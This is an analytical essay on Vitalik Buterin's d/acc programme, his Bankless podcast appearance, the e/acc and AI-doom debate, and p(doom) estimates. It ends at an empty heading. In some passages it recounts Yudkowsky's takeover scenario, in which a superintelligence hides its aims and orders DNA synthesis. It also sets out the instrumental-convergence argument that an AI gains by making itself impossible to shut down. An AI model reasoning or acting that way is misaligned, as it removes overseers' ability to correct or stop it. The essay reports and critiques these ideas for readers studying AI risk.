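# Vitalik Buterin on Bankless: d/acc, e/acc and the risk of AI doom

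## The podcast, the essay and the dispute over AI in 2023

Vitalik Buterin is a Russian-Canadian programmer and writer who co-founded Ethereum, one of the two best-known blockchains. On 27 November 2023 he published a long essay, "My techno-optimism", about which technologies people should speed up and which they should treat with care, artificial intelligence above all. Two weeks later he discussed it on Bankless, a podcast for cryptocurrency investors and builders. He calls his programme d/acc, which roughly means speeding up technology that helps people defend themselves without handing power to a few. He was arguing both with effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as it can, and with people who fear that AI will kill everyone and want to put it in a small number of trusted hands.

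A blockchain is a database that many computers maintain together, checking one another's work so that no single company or government can alter the record. Bitcoin uses one to track who owns its currency. Ethereum, which went live in 2015, also lets anyone add programs to the shared record. These programs can do some of the work of a bank or an exchange without users having to trust an operator. Buterin wrote the white paper that proposed Ethereum. In *Ethereum's Next Decade* (2025), a Bankless episode for the network's tenth birthday, he hoped that security based on "trust me" would come to look as backward as leaving drinking water untreated. He wants people to rely instead on cryptography and on code they can check.

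Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, who host Bankless, started from a similar grievance. In the notes to a July 2024 episode, they wrote that banks were the reason for the show because banks take too much and give too little. The theme runs through the episode notes collected in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of Bankless*. In 2021 the former historian Josh Rosenthal came on to ask whether the internet was a new printing press, the machine that had loosened a feudal oligarchy's hold on information. In 2022 the privacy developer Zooko discussed the American sanctions on Tornado Cash, a tool for hiding the trail of crypto payments. On the day Buterin's essay came out, Bankless released an interview with two researchers who believed that the worst threats of centralization in crypto still lay ahead. A regular listener would have learned to ask who controls any new technology, whereas people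 who worry about extinction from AI tend to start by asking whether anybody can control it at all.

### How Bankless came to AI

Buterin gave the hosts some thoughts on AI in October 2022, in Bankless' *What's Next?*, the 41-minute second half of an interview that Bankless billed as the more philosophical part. AI became a theme of the podcast in February 2023, when OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was less than three months old and had, by Adams's account, about 100 million users. To learn what this meant, the hosts invited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm.

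The hosts had prepared an agenda but abandoned it partway through. Hoffman said afterwards that nothing else on it mattered once Yudkowsky had given his view. Adams recorded an opening warning that told listeners to stay away unless they were ready for an existential crisis. He said the conversation had left him shaken and wanting to refute Yudkowsky, but that he didn't know enough to do it. He compared Yudkowsky's honesty to that of a doctor delivering a terminal diagnosis. Yudkowsky offered to come back for listeners' questions, and the hosts also suggested a joint episode with Buterin, whom they had not yet asked. Buterin came on to discuss these matters ten months later, without Yudkowsky.

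The hosts then interviewed Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend; Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture; and Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's. The first conversation also came up in episodes on other subjects. In April 2023 Sriram Krishnan, an investor in crypto companies at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, came on to talk about social media and blockchains, but the first topic after the introduction was Yudkowsky.

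### The case for doom and the case for speed

Adams was shaken by a version of the view called AI doom, which holds that AI may well cause human extinction or an outcome almost as bad. Yudkowsky's concern was superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. He defined it more strictly for the hosts, as AI that can beat any human, and human civilization as a whole, at all cognitive tasks. When Adams asked how much anyone should worry about ChatGPT itself, Yudkowsky answered "zero", because it wasn't smart enough to do anything really wrong.

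He made this precise with an idea from finance, which suited the audience. Microsoft's share price may turn out to be wrong, but an ordinary investor can't find a better estimate of next week's price than today's, so the market is efficient relative to her. A strong chess engine has the same kind of advantage in choosing actions. Its move may not be the best possible one, but a human who substitutes another will do worse. A superintelligence would have this advantage over all of humanity in every domain, so anyone who thought they saw a better way for it to reach its goals would be mistaken.

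In Yudkowsky's scenario, disaster follows from there in a few steps. A laboratory with a lot of new money, or a new algorithm, trains a system that crosses some threshold, most obviously the ability to write the next AI. That AI is better at the job than its makers, so its advantage keeps growing. If its purposes are ones that humans would not recognise as good, it has no reason to let them know it is fighting them. Yudkowsky imagined it emailing orders to laboratories that synthesise DNA and proteins, then paying some hapless person to mix what arrived in the post. The mixture would be the first stage of a manufacturing technology far more advanced than anything people have.

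The argument depends mostly on two of these steps, and neither follows from the definition of superintelligence. A system could outperform humans at everything and still have roughly the same goals as people. Or it could improve slowly enough, alongside enough other systems of nearly equal ability, for people to notice trouble and respond. Much of the disagreement among people who take the argument seriously is about how likely these two possibilities are.

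P(doom) is a person's stated probability of AI doom, but people use the term differently. Some count only extinction, while others include a future in which humans survive but permanently lose control. The time frame varies from the next ten years to the whole century. Some estimates are also conditional on somebody building superintelligence, which can make them much higher than estimates that allow for the possibility that nobody does. Without these details, it is hard to tell from two people's figures whether they disagree.

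Yudkowsky hoped that the technology would stall for ten years but did not expect it to. Accelerationists consider that hope dangerous. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, took shape on Twitter in 2022. Its name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists rank AI among the gravest threats to humanity. Supporters of e/acc hold that growth and technology have done more for people than any plan to direct them. In what they call the techno-capital machine, markets fund new technology, which creates wealth that funds the next round, with nobody in charge. They argue that a slowdown would harm people who would have been saved by an earlier cure or a richer economy, and that it would need an enforcer, who would gain power over everyone else. The description of the podcast debate *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) summarizes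 their creed as "progress is the only path forward".

Both camps expect AI to become enormously powerful. They disagree about whether anyone can control it and what happens to a person who does.

### The manifesto and the boardroom

Two events in the autumn of 2023 brought this dispute to a much wider audience. On 16 October Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the early browser company Netscape and of Andreessen Horowitz, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In a long series of short statements, many beginning "We believe", it argues that technology and free markets are the source of nearly everything good in modern life. Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented, and that those deaths are a form of murder. He also listed enemy ideas, including existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics and the precautionary principle.

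On 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI had begun as a non-profit, and a non-profit board still controlled it. Its mission put benefiting humanity ahead of investors' returns. The directors said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving the board.

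Unchained, a crypto news outlet, described the fight as broadly a split between effective altruists and accelerationists, counted Andreessen among the second group, and presented Buterin's essay as a specific response to it. This account is too simple. The board said its complaint was about candour and did not mention how fast the company was moving. But two of the directors did have ties to effective altruism, so the reading had some basis. Neither side offered much comfort to someone who distrusts concentrated power. A handful of directors had tried to settle the future of the leading AI company among themselves, and a workforce with a large financial stake in the outcome and a corporation worth trillions of dollars defeated them.

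Andreessen's manifesto is at least as likely to have prompted the essay. Buterin published six weeks after it, and his title, "My techno-optimism", uses Andreessen's word. The "My" suggests he meant something different by it. The OpenAI dispute had begun ten days before he published and helped draw readers to the essay.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen gave one of the first careful responses, two days after Buterin's essay appeared. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) observed that the essay combines ideas people often see as in tension, and that no single slogan such as "stop", "slow down" or "go faster" covers it. That description seems right. It also means that Buterin has a harder task than either rival side, because he has to show that the parts he took from each fit together.

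### Episode 200 and after

Bankless released "Vitalik Buterin's Philosophy: d/acc" on 11 December 2023 as its two-hundredth numbered episode. It runs for about 92 minutes. The title suggests that Adams and Hoffman presented the subject as the philosophy of a man their audience already knew from Ethereum. It does not mention AI or extinction, whereas Yudkowsky's episode had opened with a warning. No transcript of the conversation is known, so the essay is the better source for Buterin's exact words, together with later interviews that have transcripts, such as the one Rob Wiblin recorded for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice to people who want to work on large global problems.

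Bankless presented the accelerationists' case two months later in *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024). In the episode notes, Bankless listed its earlier interviews with Yudkowsky, Leahy, Christiano and Soares under the heading "The Decels", short for decelerationists, the accelerationists' nickname for their opponents. The heading may have been a joke for the guest's benefit, but it contrasts with the warning of a year before.

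In March 2024 the hosts devoted an episode to AI "memecoins", joke currencies whose price depends on how much attention they attract, and to how to speculate on a fashionable story. The episode notes, in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Bankless*, link to an essay on crypto and AI that Buterin had published that January. Going by the timestamps, the hosts spent about three minutes on the path to human-level AI before moving on to memecoins.

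Buterin returned on 25 June 2024, with the economist Noah Smith, for Bankless' *The Case for Authoritarianism* (2024). They and Bankless discussed the possibility that the free-for-all of online information is bringing liberal societies down, and that authoritarian states may cope with it better. They then tried to argue the opposite, and finished with what blockchains might contribute. Whether an open society can defend itself without becoming a closed one is close to the question behind d/acc. However, Bankless advertised the episode without mentioning d/acc or AI, so it is only loosely a sequel to episode 200.

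## What d/acc means and whether its argument holds

Buterin thinks an open society can defend itself and stay open if it builds the right technology. In "d/acc", the "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and differential. In the essay, he advised readers to think about defence first and then consider how the other three fit with it.

### The four d's

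Buterin uses "defence" to mean technology that makes it easier to protect people than to attack them. An "attack" is anything that goes against other people's interests and that they feel they have to react to, so scams count as well as missiles. Decentralization means that the protection should not depend on a large central body, which might one day turn on the people it protects. Democracy covers tools that help a group make decisions without leaving them to a few leaders, such as pol.is, a website for finding statements that opposing factions agree on. Buterin conceded that he was stretching the word "defence" to cover such tools, since they help well-meaning people agree and don't keep anybody out.

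The "differential" in d/acc comes from differential technology development, an older idea that Buterin traced to writing by effective altruists and that researchers at the University of Oxford set out in 2022. It means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to technologies that increase it. Buterin also considers who gains power. Suppose a government could prevent every engineered plague by fitting each citizen with a camera and a microphone. Someone who cared only about reducing that risk might want the system as soon as possible, but Buterin would not, because whoever ran it could dominate everyone else.

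Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) explains why d/acc combines defence, decentralization and acceleration by removing one at a time. Without defence, d/acc becomes a decentralized e/acc. That may prevent a dictatorship for a while, but where attack is easy, people constantly risk catastrophe or a protector who takes power permanently. Without decentralization, everyone's safety depends on a central authority that may itself be dangerous. One of his examples was the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

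### From safe places to safe technology

Buterin's argument starts from the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy attack is compared with defence, which new technology can shift either way. He argues that free government tends to do better where defence is easy. The pursuit of profit will not reliably produce the technologies that make defence easy, but people can recognise them and choose to build them, and he concludes that they should.

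Most of Buterin's evidence that easy defence helps freedom is geographical. Switzerland leaves a great deal of power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he credits its mountains with much of its survival, including through the Second World War. In Zomia, an upland region of Southeast Asia, hill peoples long lived beyond the reach of states, according to the political scientist James C. Scott. The Eurasian steppe had no such barriers, and in the 80,000 Hours interview Buterin described the outlook it bred as "conquer or be conquered". He also drew on the historian Sarah Paine's theory that maritime powers, which are protected by the sea, are more inclined than continental powers to trade and to tolerate foreigners.

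Another of Buterin's reasons came from his experience with voting schemes. Gitcoin Grants, a funding programme in the Ethereum community, used a method called quadratic funding, which rewards projects for having many supporters. The formula adds up the square roots of the gifts and squares the total. A project that gets $1 each from a hundred people is entitled to $10,000, before any scaling to fit the available pot, while one that gets $100 from a single person is entitled to $100. After some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom many members disliked, Buterin proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's share. Lots of people hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a central authority are much worse at punishing than at rewarding. Good defences reduce how often such groups have to punish. Faster vaccines, for example, remove the need to punish people for spreading a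 disease.

To support the claim about profit, he pointed to the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and to solar panels, which improved after decades of public concern about the climate. He thought the techno-capital machine alone would not have achieved either.

### Four domains

Buterin sorts defensive technology into four domains. Two are physical, one for large things and one for microscopic things. The other two are digital and differ in whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is.

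In the large-scale domain, he is most interested in infrastructure that keeps working when something breaks. He argues that in a nuclear war, broken supply chains would kill more people than blast and radiation would. A village with its own solar panels and batteries can keep pumping water after the grid fails, so an enemy gains less by attacking the grid. His favourite existing example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine online, though it is an awkward choice because a single company runs it. Solar panels can free a household from the grid, but a large industrial system has to make them first.

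The case for d/acc is clearest in biodefence. Buterin asked 80,000 Hours' listeners to imagine a plague that kills 45% of those who catch it and that each infected person passes to 18 others. Filters or ultraviolet light might clear a room's air of virus in about a minute instead of an hour. He thought this could plausibly cut the 18 to nine or fewer, though he cited no trial for that figure.

Halving transmission matters because infections multiply. In a milder disease, one person might start an outbreak in which each case leads to 2.5 more. The tenth round would then have about 9,500 new cases (2.5 to the tenth power). If clean air halves the rate to 1.25, the tenth round has about 9, and the total over all ten rounds falls from about 15,900 to about 42. The outbreak is still growing, but a further cut of just over a fifth would end it, and masks or staying at home when ill might be enough.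 Buterin's imagined plague, in which each case leads to 18 more, is much harder to stop. Halving that rate to nine cuts new cases in the fifth round from 1.9 million to about 59,000, so clean air mainly gives people more time to produce a vaccine. He therefore also wants earlier detection through sewage testing, and nasal vaccines that local facilities could make within days. He guessed that governments could get much of the neglected work done for $5 billion at most, without compelling anyone.

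Cyber defence covers cases where everyone agrees who the attacker is, such as password theft. Buterin's favourite tool here is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. For example, a website might want only the citizens of one country to vote in a poll, once each. A modern passport holds data with the government's digital signature, a code that only the government can produce but anyone can check. Normally, a voter would have to show the site this data, including her name. With a zero-knowledge proof, her phone checks the signature privately and computes a proof that the check succeeded. The site verifies the proof and learns that she holds a valid passport from that country, but not which citizen she is. Her phone also produces an identifier that is the same every time but can't be traced to her, so the site would notice if she tried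 to vote twice.

The site still has to trust the government not to issue false passports, so the method removes less central power than it may seem to. People can also sell their identities. Buterin imagined an agent paying people in a Ghanaian village $35 each for their accounts with Worldcoin, a project that scans eyes to tell people apart.

Information defence is for scams, rumours and propaganda, where people disagree about who is attacking whom. The usual remedy is an authority that decides what is true. Buterin prefers Community Notes, the system on X, formerly Twitter, through which users attach corrections to one another's posts and rate the corrections. A program fits a simple model to all the ratings:

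predicted rating = the note's helpfulness + the rater's friendliness + (the note's polarity × the rater's polarity)

Polarity is roughly a position on the political spectrum, which the program infers from who agrees with whom. Suppose 90 raters lean right and 10 lean left. All 90 on the right approve of note A, but nobody on the left does. Note B gets approval from 63 on the right and 7 on the left. In a simple vote, A beats B by 90 to 70. If the right has a polarity of +1 and the left −1, and friendliness is ignored, the model fits A with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a polarity of 0.5, which predicts complete approval on the right and none on the left. It fits B with a helpfulness of 0.7 and a polarity of zero. Because X favours notes with high helpfulness, it ranks B above A.

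Buterin went through the top-ranked notes and found that the method worked as intended. One of them pointed out that a picture of a drone show over Mexico City was AI-generated, which is useful to know whatever one's politics. But agreement takes time, and early in the Gaza war some notes appeared a day after the posts they corrected, when readers had already made up their minds. Users also complained that Russia was using large numbers of accounts to vote down notes about Ukraine.

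### What crypto contributes

Clean air and Community Notes don't need a blockchain, and Buterin acknowledged in *d/acc: one year later* that much of d/acc goes far beyond what crypto people usually discuss. But he sees real connections between the two. Blockchain developers have paid for much of the work on zero-knowledge proofs, and they have a strong interest in software without bugs because a single mistake can cost their users all their money. Crypto communities also like trying out new tools together, and some of them have money to give away.

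Buterin's largest gift was far larger than he expected. In 2021 he received a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, and gave much of it to an Indian Covid relief fund. He thought the fund would raise at most $25 million from it, but it raised about $470 million. More than half paid for Covid relief and medical infrastructure in India, and another part went to Balvi, which funds open-source work on airborne disease.

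In the essay, Buterin offered blockchain advocates d/acc as a newer and broader story than their old one about hyperinflation and banks. Adams and Hoffman, whose podcast grew out of a complaint about banks, were a natural audience. They have some grounds for applying the label to their industry, but it fits cryptographers and security engineers much better than traders. When Rob Wiblin told Buterin that crypto's practical uses had underwhelmed him for a decade, Buterin disputed little of this. High fees had made blockchains useless for nearly everything until about 2021. In 2024 most of the new zero-knowledge applications were still demonstrations, and his best example of a non-financial product in wide use was Farcaster, a social network. He described half of crypto as people making money from dog coins, though their transaction fees help pay the zero-knowledge researchers.

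Buterin also said that when he recommends something to the Ethereum community, people change about 10% of what they do and redescribe the other 90% as furthering his vision. The same could easily happen with d/acc on a podcast that covers both privacy research and memecoins.

### Mountains, castles and dual use

The step from geography to technology is weaker than Buterin makes it sound. An army can carry most military equipment across a border and use it to invade, which it can't do with the Alps. A missile shield may also make its owner more willing to attack, because the owner has less to fear from retaliation. The sea kept Britain safe at home while its navy helped it conquer much of the world. And a secure border protects a dictatorship as well as a democracy.

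Castles are an even better counterexample, because they made defence easy but helped lords rule the people around them. Buterin saw the problem, and in 2025 he specified that he wanted defence like Switzerland's and Zomia's, not like that of feudal lords. The amendment is sensible, but it means that easy defence doesn't produce freedom by itself. Someone applying d/acc has to ask whom a technology protects, and from whom. A few well-chosen places can make the link between defence and freedom plausible without showing how strong it is.

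Many technologies also serve both sides. Buterin's example is nuclear physics, which produced both weapons and power stations. Nielsen thought sorting technologies into offensive and defensive would be very tricky. He noted that many nuclear states have described their weapons as defensive, and that a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, which doesn't make the vaccine a weapon. He found it often clearer, though still tricky, to ask whose interest a technology serves. Buterin had already addressed this kind of objection by pointing out that "freedom" has blurred edges too, and people don't abandon the concept for that reason. That is a fair answer for air filters, which are very hard to hurt anyone with, but it helps much less with general-purpose tools such as AI, where nearly every use is near the boundary between offense and defense.

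Buterin is more cautious about weapons than the word "defence" suggests. He told 80,000 Hours that Ukraine, which has no real navy, had cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, which could suggest that cheap weapons would make every island safe. But an engineer who starts building weapons because of Ukraine may find a year later that they matter in Gaza, in a war she sees quite differently. Buterin doubts that anyone can pick one country and trust it to remain both good and dominant. His caution makes the programme more consistent but leaves him with less to offer a country under invasion now.

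### Who pays for defence

Even if builders can identify defensive technology, they may have too little incentive to build it. Nielsen saw this as a central gap in Buterin's argument. Safety is often a public good, which means everyone benefits whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of it. The makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He asked how Buterin would change the market and found no answer in the essay.

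D/acc relies on people choosing defensive projects and on their peers admiring them for it. Admiration can substitute for money for a while, but each generation would have to pass the habit on to the next. Some cultures, including the major religions, have lasted that way for centuries. Still, a culture that asks people to act against their incentives is fragile, and an AI company can offer an engineer a lot of money to work on something else.

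Buterin's first reply was that every attempt to improve the world has this problem. That's true, but it doesn't help anyone raise money. His 2025 essay has a better answer, which is to build new ways to fund public goods. Quadratic funding was an early attempt, but two people who colluded and put in enormous sums could take almost the whole pot. Buterin designed a version that limits how much any pair of contributors can direct to a project, so someone who controls *k* accounts can extract at most a fixed amount times *k* squared. Popular projects still did better than obscure but essential ones, so he then proposed "deep funding". Jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and competing AI models extend their judgements to thousands of other cases. These ideas are worth taking seriously, but none has yet done as much for d/acc as a memecoin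 has.

### When openness helps the attacker

Defence and decentralization can also conflict. AI models that anyone can download spread power widely, including to criminals. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers combined automated hacking software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the software was designed for defensive red teaming, in which security staff attack their own organisation to find its weak points.

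So attackers were using both an open technology and a defensive one. But the agency also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. This partly supports Buterin, since it suggests that organisations could have protected themselves without anyone restricting open models. It also suggests that he puts too much weight on invention, because the defences already existed and the victims had not put them in place.

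Buterin expects AI to favour the defender in the end. If everyone has a perfect bug-finding program, developers will run it before they release their code, and attackers will find nothing to exploit. There are already signs of this. The NCSC's chief executive said that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He still expected a surge in attacks, because the same tools help attackers find old flaws at scale. Another NCSC official warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By 1 December the agency was writing of a "major step change" in offensive capability (*A major step change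 in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). Its reassurance about good practice applied to that autumn's attacks, and stronger models may find weaknesses that good practice doesn't cover.

Wiblin put to Buterin a more general worry from the cryptographer Wei Dai. AI may speed up research in every field at once, and a single field that favours attackers could be enough for disaster. Buterin answered that strong defences in other fields can compensate for one that favours attackers. Cannon defeated castles, yet it isn't clear that warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago.

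That reply works if people survive the first defeat. Nielsen worried about "recipes for ruin", his term for undiscovered technologies that would be easy to make and could destroy civilization. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If some do, he thinks the only sensible policy is probably to avoid learning them, and d/acc includes no account of how a decentralized world would manage that. Buterin did leave room for such a policy when he told Wiblin that the next decade might show that some specific sectors have to slow down, in addition to all the defensive work.

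## Against e/acc: the direction of technology and the chance of doom

Buterin is reluctant to slow any technology down, and he wrote in the essay that he made his cautious arguments "with a heavy heart". Accelerationists could agree with much of the essay. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thought it might be the only thing that both Marc Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, a Twitter account that warns about extinction, had ever shared approvingly. Unlike e/acc, Buterin thinks that people have to choose which technologies come first and that AI is different in kind from earlier inventions.

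### The cost of delay

His main evidence that technology has been beneficial is a chart of life expectancy over the past century. The world wars, the Spanish flu and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward all appear as dips, but the overall rise is much larger. He told 80,000 Hours that life in Germany was significantly better in 1955 than in 1930, despite everything that happened in between. He finds that people in fast-growing countries see this kind of improvement more readily. An economy that grows by 6% a year is about 2.4 times as large after fifteen years, while one that grows by 1% is only 16% larger.

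If technology saves lives on this scale, holding it back causes deaths. Buterin thinks the US Food and Drug Administration is far too willing to delay or block the medicines it reviews. He complained that bioethicists treat 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a late treatment as a statistic. He saw the slow approval of Covid tests and of vaccines for Covid and malaria as confirmation of this problem. Regulators have a reason to err toward delay, because it is usually easier to identify the people a bad drug harmed than the people an earlier approval would have saved.

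In November 2023 Buterin polled his followers on three platforms about what should happen to a technology too dangerous for general use. They could choose to give one body a monopoly on it or to delay it for ten years. Large majorities chose delay, whichever monopolist he proposed. This surprised him, and he worried that people had forgotten how much is lost when progress is delayed by a decade. But a blockchain founder's followers probably dislike monopolies more than most people do, so the polls are poor evidence of what anyone else thinks.

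The life-expectancy chart combines the effects of helpful technologies, such as antibiotics, and harmful ones, such as leaded petrol. It supports a presumption in favour of new technology but doesn't show whether any particular technology is good. Nielsen, who shares Buterin's unease about slowing down, added that progress sometimes means giving up a technology. His examples included asbestos, lead, the pesticide DDT and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He thought people were quite good at this, even when an enormously profitable industry depended on the technology.

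### Who cleaned the air

Buterin illustrated his view with three versions of a popular internet cartoon about a boy on a road. In the accelerationists' version, a bear is chasing the boy and the only road leads to a bright castle, so he should run. In the pessimists' version there is no bear, and the road ahead leads to a dark castle. In Buterin's own version, the bear is there and the road forks, with one branch leading to the bright castle and the other to the dark one, so the boy has to move but also has to choose his road carefully.

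An accelerationist would trust the techno-capital machine to take technology in the right direction, since profits draw money to what works and nobody has to know in advance what that will be. People got cheap computers largely this way. The process works less well when a product can harm people who neither buy nor sell it.

Buterin uses London's Great Smog of 1952 as an example. A household that burned cheap coal paid for the coal but not for the damage to its neighbours' lungs, so it had little reason to stop. London's air had been even dirtier in the late nineteenth century, when people accepted it as normal. Buterin saw a faster change on his visits to China. In 2014 the smog was bad enough, by one estimate, to take more than five years off people's lives, but by 2020 the air often seemed to him as clean as in many Western cities. He concluded that one generation of technology often causes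 a problem that the next one fixes, but only because people set out to fix it.

An accelerationist could correctly answer that economic growth supplied the gas and electric heating that replaced coal, and the money to pay for them. A poor country without alternatives would have found a ban on smoky coal very hard to bear. But Britain also passed a Clean Air Act in 1956, which gave people a reason to buy the substitutes, and many households would have switched later without it. I would not expect an AI company to have a stronger incentive to limit the harm it causes than a coal-burning household did, because the company collects the revenue from a powerful new system but shares any risk of extinction with eight billion people.

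### A new kind of mind

Buterin concedes that pessimists about earlier inventions have, on balance, always turned out wrong, which is a good reason to press ahead if AI belongs with the printing press and the aeroplane. But he puts AI in a much smaller group of events, such as humans surpassing other primates and multicellular life surpassing single cells. Wiblin suggested that AI might plausibly be both a tool and a successor. Buterin agreed that it had so far been entirely a tool, but pointed out that it keeps passing the tests people propose for being human. He thought that in 2022 or 2023 it had passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

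A more capable species can ruin a weaker one without hating it. The argument that AI might do this rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want some of the same things as means to those goals. Suppose an AI chooses whatever actions make its goal most likely to succeed. Whether the goal is to prove theorems or run a factory, it will usually help to have more energy, money and computing power, and to stay switched on. If the AI has a 90% chance of finishing a project when people leave it alone, but a 20% chance that they will shut it down first, its overall chance of success is 72% (0.8 × 0.9). It can raise this to 90% by making itself impossible to shut down. People control resources the AI could use and might turn it off, so a superintelligence might find it useful to get them out of the way, whatever its goal.

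Buterin said nobody knows how to give an AI the goal of protecting people in a way that still works when it meets a situation its makers didn't foresee. He ranks a hostile superintelligence as a greater danger than nuclear war or an engineered plague because those would probably leave parts of civilization intact to rebuild, whereas a superintelligence could go after the survivors, perhaps even on Mars.

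The reasoning is sound for an AI that pursues an open-ended goal in the real world with few limits on how it does so. It is much weaker for one that completes a small task and stops, or that cares how it gets its results. Chess engines far outplay people, as Nielsen observed, but show no sign of taking over the world championship. Buterin called the whole story speculative and warned readers to be wary of arguments with many steps. He thought it deserved at least a little worry because it had survived more than a decade of scrutiny. That survival is only modest evidence, because for most of that decade nobody had an AI capable enough to test the story on.

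### Buterin's p(doom)

On 27 November 2023, the day the essay came out, Buterin wrote in a Twitter post about existential risk: "My p(doom) is around 0.1", or about 10%. In the essay, he gave no estimate of his own but reproduced a chart of other people's estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone or do something almost as bad, and noted that quite a few were above 25%. He probably meant the same outcome in his post, but he didn't define p(doom) or give a time period there.

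Bankless' *What Vitalik Thinks* (2023), the newsletter announcing episode 200, described a conversation about "tech progress, AI doomers and effective accelerationism" but gave no probability. The 10% figure therefore comes from the Twitter post, and there is no good basis for crediting it to the podcast.

In 2024 Wiblin asked Buterin whether he still put the chance of "a terrible outcome from AI, like extinction" at around 10%. Buterin said he had lowered it slightly, to "maybe 9%, maybe 8%". Again, neither specified a time frame. In August 2025 Buterin gave 12% on Doom Debates, a YouTube show hosted by Liron Shapira, who thinks doom is likely.

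His main reason for the lower figure in 2024 was that AI seemed to have improved less in the year to March 2024 than in the year before. He suspected that much of the earlier jump came from companies discovering that it was worth spending vastly more on training, a discovery they could make only once. Wiblin was doubtful, since GPT-4 had cost something like $100 million and large technology companies could afford far more. Buterin also saw some signs that companies had become more careful, though he wasn't convinced of it. The slowdown he perceived did not last, so his main reason for the 2024 figure no longer holds. A move from 10% to 8% and then to 12% is small for a guess of this kind, so it is safer to say that he has stayed near one in ten.

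That puts him in the middle of a wide range. The estimates in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) go as high as 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. At the other end, the computer scientist Yann LeCun considers any number a wild guess and doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a hundred years.

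The estimated chance of doom can depend as much on how doom is defined as on who is estimating it. Paul Christiano, one of the guests Bankless interviewed after Yudkowsky, gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance that building it would cause extinction.

### What one in ten implies

A made-up example shows how p(doom) affects the case for speed. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by ten years would cut p(doom) from 10% to 5%, and that doom means everyone dies. Among 8 billion people, the delay would save 400 million lives in expectation (0.05 × 8 billion). About 600 million people would die of all causes during those ten years, but only the deaths that AI would have prevented count against the delay. If AI would have prevented a third of them, the delay would lead to 200 million deaths, half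 the number it would prevent in expectation. The two numbers would be equal if AI would have prevented two thirds.

More generally, the delay saves lives on balance when

cut in p(doom) × 8 billion > share of deaths AI would prevent × 600 million

or, dividing both sides by 8 billion, when the cut is larger than 7.5 percentage points times that share. Someone whose p(doom) is 1% can gain at most one point from waiting, so for her a ten-year delay is too long if AI would prevent more than about 13% of deaths. Someone at 50% who expects the delay to remove ten points should wait even if AI would have prevented every death in the decade. At 10%, the answer depends on guesses about medicine and about how much safer the delay would make AI.

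Wiblin, whose own estimate was similar to Buterin's, called it "almost a maximally inconvenient probability" for deciding what to do. Buterin compared the dilemma to Covid. Nobody would have closed anything for an ordinary flu, and he thought nearly everyone would have agreed to close everything for a disease that killed 45% of its victims, but people fought about Covid because it was in between. He said the best ideas about Covid came from people who stopped treating it as a one-dimensional problem. D/acc applies the same thought to AI, in that someone who can't tell whether to speed up or slow down can still build things that help in both cases.

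The example leaves out a lot. Most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would kill children too, so counting years of life rather than deaths favours delay, at least if AI would not have cured ageing. AI might also prevent other disasters, such as a pandemic, which favours speed. Above all, the cut from 10% to 5% is an assumption, since waiting ten years would make AI safer only if people used the time to learn how.

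Counting future generations changes the result drastically. In *AI doomers will doom us*, a critique of the movement, Haldar traces this part of the argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom counted the loss from extinction as all the minds, biological or digital, that could ever live on the planets within humanity's reach. Even if only 100 billion people would otherwise live after us, a five-point cut saves 5.4 billion lives in expectation, and a cut of about 0.6 points would justify losing all 600 million.

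Some philosophers reject this way of counting because they hold that a person who never exists has lost nothing. On their view, extinction is bad mainly for those it kills. The argument can also justify centuries of delay for a tiny reduction in risk. An accelerationist can even use it to oppose a slowdown, since one that ended in permanent stagnation or a permanent world dictatorship would also greatly harm future generations.

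### Verdon's reply

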